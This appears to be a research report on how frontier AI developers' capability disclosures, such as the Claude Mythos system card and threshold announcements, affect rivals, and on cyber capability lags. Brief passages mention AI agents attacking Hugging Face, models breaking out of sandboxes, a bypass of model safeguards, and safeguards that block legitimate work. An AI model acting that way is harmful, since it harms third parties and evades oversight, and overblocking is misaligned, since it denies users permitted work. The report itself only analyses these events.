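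Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying ideas alone. Even if the company understood a new model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader continued to advance. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they still have to work out most of the details themselves.

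### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most systematic measurements of how quickly developers catch up come from open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had measured a lag of about three months, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

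Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published separate figures for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The other uses simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The main network has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

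| Test | Open-weight model | Roughly equal to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

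AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the 32-step result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true lag could be slightly shorter. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

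These lags measure the age of the closed model that an open model has matched, and catching up with the current leader could take much longer. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on one popular index, scoring 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

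The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Most of these measurements also start from the day the leader released its model, although the leader may have had the capability for months by then.

### Why a short lag doesn't prove that disclosure caused it

If open models followed closed ones after a few months, that would not by itself show that published results help rivals. The same pattern would appear if rivals ignored every system card, since developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and benefit from the same improvements in hardware. A rival that waits saves money even if the leader publishes nothing. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B on newer chips that were up to six times as efficient, which is part of the reason it cost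 so much less than GPT-3.

Independent discovery can produce even shorter lags. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 155.9. Two weeks later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. None of the three companies could have copied another's model in that time. Years of reading each other's publications may have helped them reach similar scores, but no particular disclosure can explain why the scores were so close.

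Distillation is probably the strongest competing explanation for how quickly Chinese developers copy capabilities. Epoch AI guesses that it makes up for a large part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 using about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

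These explanations are hard to separate because developers usually publish a system card on the day the model goes on sale, so rivals learn that the capability exists and gain the chance to distill the model at the same time. The most useful comparison would therefore be between models whose developers announced a capability but restricted access, and models that anyone could use but whose developers had not mentioned the capability. If rivals caught up faster with models in the first group, distillation could not be the reason. Claude Mythos Preview belongs in the first group because Anthropic published its results before releasing it.

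Another approach is to follow one rival across several areas. Better chips should speed up all of the rival's work, while an announcement about hacking should speed up its work on hacking in particular. The lag on AISI's cyber tests shrank after most of 2025 while Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly, roughly as expected if cyber announcements had an effect. But the two organisations used different tests over different periods. Zhipu, which made the leading open model in AISI's tests, has also been accused of distilling cyber abilities from American models, which would produce the same pattern.

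Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard such cases are to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released K3 ten weeks later, and it rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested K3's ability to write exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

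The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain the gap. That would make sense if American safeguards prevent rivals from collecting answers that contain working exploits. Moonshot had known for about three months that models could write such exploits, but K3 still fell well short. Three months is roughly the length of one training run, so the result doesn't rule out a slower effect of that knowledge.

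The most direct evidence would be rivals' records from before and after an announcement, showing when a project started, how much compute it received and who argued for it. A project that began before the announcement, such as DeepMind's early work on Gopher, points to independent discovery. If the worked example is right, the largest changes should come from companies that had doubted the capability was feasible. Only the companies have those records, so outsiders mostly have to rely on interviews like Cottier's.

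## What did rivals do after Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Competitors could read how capable the model was, but most could not use it, test it themselves or train on its outputs. Their actions over the next three months provide the fullest public record of how rivals behave after such a disclosure.

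### What Anthropic and AISI disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. It was the first system card the company had published without making the model generally available. Anthropic said it held the model back mainly because of its hacking ability, and that its safety framework had not required the decision. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

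The cyber results mostly compare Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software from a short description. Mythos scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. Mythos also solved each of 35 hacking-contest challenges in all ten attempts, and Anthropic decided that the test no longer revealed much about the best models. A third test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Mythos could exploit four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

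Anthropic also reported general benchmarks. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos outscored the best competitor Anthropic listed in 17 of 18 comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those 17. All of these figures came from Anthropic and were not independently verified.

The passage on the pace of progress may interest rivals most. Using its own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, Anthropic found that its models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as they had before, depending on where it placed the start of the change. This raised a safety question because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed it. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the staff involved, who confirmed that the gains came from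 human research without much help from AI. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but left it out of the system card as "research-sensitive".

Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic's researchers had found something important, but not what it was. Anthropic could hardly have left this out, since part of its safety conclusion depends on it. The card reveals little else about method. It says the training data includes web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, which is true of almost any modern language model.

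In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the model's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A rival already improving its own model's coding could infer that hacking ability might come with it, without special training.

Under Project Glasswing, eleven outside organisations would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in critical software. They included Apple, Microsoft and Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, and it monitored their use but did not block their requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

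Anthropic claimed that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described only a few, after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that will let it show later that it already had the details.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary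 IT parts.

AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would be able to attack a well-defended system. Rivals probably still had more reason to trust these results than Anthropic's, because AISI had nothing to sell and ran the same tests on models from several developers.

### OpenAI's restricted models

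A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model fine-tuned to be more permissive with security work. OpenAI presented the model as preparation for more capable models over the next few months (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The company also planned to open its vetted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

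Many observers saw OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber as a reply to Anthropic. In a blog post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the model OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos. The trade publication SecureWorld (2026) put the launch under a headline about an "AI Defense Race" that was heating up. But Willison noted that OpenAI had started the access programme in February, two months before the Mythos announcement.

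OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about nine days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent tests found the ordinary GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software bugs. An unnamed source familiar with the cyber version told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos.

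The two companies were competing over access as well as capability. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations, while OpenAI let individuals apply by verifying their identity with a government document. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI developers would have models of the same class within six to 12 months. On 6 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for security professionals, which was closer to OpenAI's approach.

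### Commentary in China

Anthropic doesn't officially offer its models in China, but Chinese developers and journalists follow them closely. *Claude Mythos*, the newsletter ChinaTalk's selection of translated reactions from the days after the launch, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims. A pseudonymous writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to publish results but restrict the model, reasoning that defenders act only when someone discloses a threat, while releasing the capability could set off a catastrophe.

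Cyber Zen Heart, a well-known technology account, observed that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is." It attributed this partly to real concern about safety and partly to a wish to control pricing and access.

The gloomiest commentary came from Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs. Its article compared Project Glasswing to a protection racket, but also made a serious argument about trailing developers, which had grown used to leading companies selling their best models cheaply to millions of people. If the leaders stop, the article argued, trailing developers will no longer be able to distill those models and will find it harder to learn how they work or solve problems. It added that the leaders would then also become more secretive internally to prevent leaks.

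Anthropic had given Chinese developers proof that a capability existed but withheld the outputs that would have helped them copy it. Founder Park expected the loss of access to matter more than the proof, and it may well be right about companies that can't afford the leaders' computing power.

### The June export order and "China's version of Mythos"

Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Fable was for general use and had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but stronger safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. The only quick way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering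 the suspension.

The published results do not seem to have triggered the order, which did not cover Mythos Preview, whose scores had been public for two months. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, and that it understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had a strong interest in making the order look unreasonable, but the administration's public explanation was also about hostile actors getting past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government was worried about access, though the earlier disclosures may have made officials more alarmed about what lay behind the safeguards.

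Anthropic's defence also gave rivals some information. In April it had described Mythos as a leap in cyber skills. In June it argued that the ability shown in the reported bypass was widely available from other models, and named GPT-5.5. The two claims are compatible because the bypass had exposed only minor, known flaws, but they show that a developer's account of its lead can depend on whether it is warning the public or defending a product.

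The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its most capable models to test before release. Anthropic also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring attacks on safeguards. Officials will therefore see some results before the public does, and at least one competitor will help decide how to score them.

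On 24 June, while the controls were still in force, the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology unveiled two AI tools at a conference in Beijing. The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the one that searches for software flaws "China's version of Mythos", according to *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The company claimed that the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify either figure.

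Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic capability, so 360 had combined existing models with security databases, expert knowledge and automated tools instead of waiting for a better model. AISI's later tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also showed a gap. Zhou argued that China faced "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan software with models like Mythos and Chinese companies could not. He also described such tools as a strategic asset for both attack and defence.

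### Did the disclosure set off a race?

Within three months of Anthropic's announcement, its closest American competitor had released two cyber models for approved users and a Chinese company had named a product after Mythos. This timing suggests that the announcement prompted rivals to act, but doesn't prove it. The table lists the timing of each response alongside any sign that the work began earlier.

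| Response | Time since 7 April | Sign that the work began earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 1 week | OpenAI had opened its vetted-access programme in February |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2 weeks | Developers need months to train a new model |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 1 month | It is a version of GPT-5.5 |
| 360's two tools | 11 weeks | None in public |

OpenAI must have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 before the card appeared. It could perhaps have fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber in a week, but the programme around that model was older. Anthropic's announcement may still have led OpenAI to bring forward the launch of a nearly finished model. Hurried releases were one of the effects that Shevlane and colleagues predicted in 2023, but no public evidence shows whether OpenAI did this.

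360 is the most likely example of a company that changed its plans because of Mythos. Zhou cited Mythos as the reason his company could not wait, and 11 weeks might be enough time to build a tool around existing models. But 360 sells security products, and mentioning Mythos would have brought it attention even if its engineers had started the project a year earlier.

### Were rivals already on course?

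AISI had measured rapid progress in AI hacking before anyone outside Anthropic saw the card. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then lowered the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both then beat the faster trend by a wide margin, although AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

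Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack when AISI tested it. OpenAI matched the most striking of AISI's April results with a model it probably began training before Anthropic published its results, which is fairly good evidence that the two companies were working in parallel.

But by then Mythos had improved too. In the same round of tests, it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and the industrial simulation in three of ten. This seems to be because AISI had tested two versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger version that partners received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who saw little difference between the two companies may have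 been looking at results for the weaker Mythos.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test a model's ability to build attacks from known flaws, into an index. On this index, the April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

If progress had followed the trend, the best models would have reached GPT-5.5's level around late July and Mythos's around early November. These central estimates put OpenAI three to four months behind Anthropic at the trend's rate of progress. The intervals around the estimates overlap, so the real gap could be much smaller. OpenAI was clearly on course to build a model like Mythos, though it probably didn't have one yet when Anthropic published its results.

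The trend itself can't show what would have happened without disclosure, since earlier publications may have contributed to it.

### Were the claims inflated?

Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both steps of a cyberattack, finding a flaw and building something that exploits it. Epoch AI found strong support for the claim about exploitation, where Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 on the newer benchmarks that still had room for improvement. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear.

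Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos's capabilities may explain only part of this increase, because Anthropic was also giving partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget.

Aisle, a security startup, tested this idea on the examples Anthropic had published and claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws. That weakens the impression that only Mythos could have found them. But recognising a flaw that someone has already singled out may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code, where a model also has to ignore thousands of harmless oddities. Epoch AI's account suggests that Mythos's advantage lies mainly in this kind of search, because it raised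 fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

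Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score to 74%, according to Epoch AI. If Mythos Preview's score still stands, its lead over Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, one of Anthropic's headline comparisons, falls from 16 points to nine.

360's claims have much less support. The confirmed flaws were about 3% of the total, and AsiaOne's report doesn't break the total down by severity, so readers can't compare it with the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners reported. The rest may be real flaws awaiting review, or may include many duplicates and false alarms. Supporting Zhou's claim of "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" would require a test on the same targets, and 360 does not seem to have published one.

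Both companies could profit from exaggeration, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's main claim about exploitation held up in independent testing, but its claim about discovery looks overstated. Even an overstated claim could have influenced rivals that could not run Mythos.

### When did rivals find out?

Some people outside Anthropic learned about Mythos well before 7 April, because a draft announcement leaked in March. Cyber Zen Heart's commentary drew on leaked documents, published through Fortune, in which Anthropic described a new tier of model "larger than Opus". Competitors could therefore have known that a larger model existed before they saw any scores. The card then showed how much the model had improved and how it performed on specific tests.

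In late March, Anthropic also accidentally released nearly 2,000 files of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. GeekPark cited a security researcher who thought the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to copy American technology. The code could help a rival improve its own agents more directly than a benchmark score could. If Chinese coding tools improved during the spring, the leak would be at least as plausible a cause as the system card.

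Many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the launch. Google was one of them, so its researchers may have learned things about the model that are not in the card, even though the terms limited how they could use it. We therefore can't assume that Google knew only what Anthropic published when it built its later models.

The case shows only that a company can withhold a model and still provoke public responses from rivals, and that at least one rival was close behind before it could have reacted. It can't show that the card made anyone faster, because the card, the leaks, the publicity and the partners' access all came within a few weeks.

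Chinese developers come closest to a test of disclosure without distillation, because they had neither partner access nor official access to Claude. But Anthropic began selling Fable 5 nine weeks after it published the card, and a developer needs longer than that to train a new model.

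## What does a developer tell rivals when it announces a crossed capability threshold?

When a developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it names a level, sometimes without publishing any scores, and anyone can look up that level in the developer's safety framework. If OpenAI places a model at Critical in cybersecurity, for example, a rival learns roughly what the model can do without seeing any test results. By contrast, Anthropic published detailed scores when it withheld Mythos Preview.

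How much rivals learn from an announcement about a capability threshold depends on its wording. Developers have announced that a model has reached a threshold, that they can't tell whether it has, that they will act as if it had and, in one case, that they expect future models to reach one.

### The announcements so far

The table lists the main announcements since May 2025. CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is its threshold for help with new ones.

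| Date | Developer and model | Announcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Launches under ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treats the model as High in biology | Precaution |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, future models | Plans as though each could reach High in cybersecurity | Precaution, before any crossing |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treats the model as High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
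| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Early tests and expert opinion |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | May meet Critical | "Preliminary evidence" |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Reaches CB-1 but not CB-2 | Judgement |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's own tests |
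| November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Reaches neither CB-2 nor the AI research threshold | Tests and judgement |
| The day after the Mythos 5.2 release | Anthropic, future models | AI research threshold met | Expected progress |

### What each wording tells a rival

The ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 were meant to prevent theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests put the model below the threshold. Because Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, a rival could infer only that it was less sure about Opus 4.

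Rivals can learn even less from a precautionary announcement. In late 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which described its planning and not any particular model. Rivals therefore learned less from the High label on GPT-5.3-Codex two months later than they would have otherwise.

Saying that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability is more informative, because OpenAI's definition of Critical is so demanding. A model that might be able to break into many well-protected systems unaided is probably at least close to being able to do so. OpenAI gave no scores on 7 August, but it credited Astra with significant advances in coding as well as hacking, and said it had reached its conclusion the night before. Rivals therefore knew almost four weeks before the release that a much stronger general model was coming.

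Whether a developer says it can't rule out a crossed threshold also depends on how good its tests are. If its model gets nearly full marks on every available test, the developer can't rule this out, even if the model is still well short of the threshold. A rival can't tell from outside whether the announcement reflects a more capable model or tests that have become too easy.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say without hedging that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra's attacks on the 20 recent flaws in the updated ExploitBench, during which it found and used two more that nobody had reported. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A rival that had read the August post already suspected that Astra was near the threshold, so these details probably taught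 it more than the word "Critical" did.

An announcement that a model has not reached a threshold can hide a lot of progress. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 5.5 nor Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult biology and chemistry problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's verdict, but thezvi complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed it.

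The last entry in the table concerns Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Its system card concluded that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automating AI research. A day later, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed. Both statements can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

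Thezvi believes that Mythos 5.2 had already crossed the threshold, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling. He also points out that METR tested an earlier version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

The sentence in the S-1 may be the most useful in the whole record for a rival deciding how much to spend next year. In it, Anthropic discloses that it expects its own progress to speed up sharply, and it does so in a document where misleading investors can be very expensive. Most of the other announcements concern a particular existing model, and OpenAI's December 2025 announcement about future models was only a precaution.

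### Why the same word can mean different levels

Each company writes its own thresholds. The table compares the top level in OpenAI's framework with the nearest equivalent at Anthropic.

| Area | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out a novel attack given only a broad goal | Runs cyber operations entirely by itself, develops new offensive methods and adapts to stay inside the target |
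| Biology | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without people | Gives a well-funded team what it would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists for |
| AI research | Fully automates research, or achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |

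Threshold labels can mislead rivals about which developer is ahead, most clearly in hacking. OpenAI rates Astra Critical, while Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2, the upper level on Anthropic's own scale. A rival comparing the labels might conclude that OpenAI is a level ahead, but Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 has essentially saturated it too. These scores suggest that some of the apparent gap comes from the companies' different definitions, though one benchmark can't show that the models are equal, especially one that OpenAI suspects was partly in Astra's training data.

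The definitions differ more for AI research. To illustrate a doubled pace of progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a baseline in which "effective scaleup", a measure that combines extra computing power with better algorithms, grows ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, which on the same baseline would mean about 59,000-fold growth in a year. If both companies announced that they had crossed these thresholds, OpenAI would be claiming a far larger speed-up.

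The two developers also use different baselines. OpenAI decides whether a model is High in biology by asking how much the model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares against a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

A company's threshold definitions also change over time. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its AI research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI that only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. A rival that tracks progress by these labels therefore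 has to check which version of the framework each one came from.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has since proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also published how its own models' perplexity had changed over time, but outsiders cannot check the internal code it used to calculate the values.

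A measure like this would solve the problem of labels with different meanings, but it would also reveal more than the labels do. If every company published comparable perplexity values, each could see how far ahead of or behind the others it was.

### Is danger a form of marketing?

A reputation for building dangerous models can help a developer with governments and job candidates as well as customers and investors. Governments are more likely to consult a company whose models affect national security. Ambitious researchers may want to work where the strongest models are, and some of them want to help make those models safe.

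Some people accuse companies of using safety announcements to advertise, and it's easy to see why. On the day OpenAI declared Astra Critical, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with a system card that described them as having the "strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", a phrase that could both describe a risk and help sell the models.

The launch of Mythos 5.2 mixed the two even more. Anthropic kept the model's full hacking ability for vetted users but promoted the model with a test in which it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer called the model "astonishingly good". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers could use the model through Claude Security, a code-scanning product,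 without joining the vetting programme. Companies can therefore sell a restricted capability through a safer product, and the restriction may make the capability seem more valuable.

The usual reply is that restricting a product gives up revenue. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then limited its strongest hacking functions to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also block ordinary customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, by mistaking it for misuse. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

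The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company looking only for publicity would probably claim only High. Not every delay over the summer resulted from the Critical label. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra played no part in that attack.

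These costs are real, but they don't prove that the developer has the capability. Economists regard a costly action as a good signal only if it would cost a bluffer more than an honest sender, and withholding a product can cost a bluffer less. Suppose a danger label brings publicity worth 5. A developer with a first-rate hacking model could have sold that ability for 8, so it loses 3 by withholding it. A developer with a mediocre model could have sold the ability for only 2, so it gains 3.

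A restriction is therefore weak evidence that a model is as capable as its developer claims. It is better evidence that the developer is sincere once outside testers have confirmed the capability, as they did for Mythos Preview and to a large extent for Astra, because the developer is giving up something valuable. Developers also seem to find restrictions burdensome, since they relax them when they can. Anthropic reported that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and claimed that the safeguards were as robust as before.

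Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered a version of the charge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes his reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos, and acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Thezvi doesn't believe any of them was a scheme, but thinks other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. That seems about right. A company can be worried about a model and also pleased with the headlines, but rivals mostly need to know whether the claim is true.

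Share prices could show whether investors treat danger as good news, but there is little evidence because Anthropic went public only after the last announcement in the first table. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the company's shares were up 8%, to $99, around the time it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The rise suggests that the caution didn't alarm investors, but it was one price movement in a newly listed company, and the announcement concerned a delay, not a crossed threshold.

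Share prices of cybersecurity companies would instead reflect whether investors expect the models to replace existing security products. They might fall if investors expected that, or rise if the companies were among the partners with early access. Economists usually measure such effects by comparing prices just before and after the news. That would be difficult for Astra because OpenAI released the news in three stages over 25 days, while investors were also reacting to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody seems to have published a convincing measurement.

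### How rivals' levels change the safety rules

A threshold announcement also matters to rivals because some safety frameworks now depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area".

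The clause allows the change only if OpenAI judges that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and acknowledges it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

If OpenAI concluded that an open-weight model such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had reached High in cybersecurity, almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective than that model's, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The limit on overall risk would then have to be the main constraint, but it would also be easier to satisfy, because relaxing the rules on one more model adds less risk when attackers can already get the dangerous capability elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause allowing OpenAI to relax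 its rules when the company introduced it.

Under OpenAI's framework, when internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds. This applies to ordinary decisions, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce it. A rival's published level could therefore influence OpenAI's safeguards without anyone outside the company noticing.

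In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August may change these clauses.

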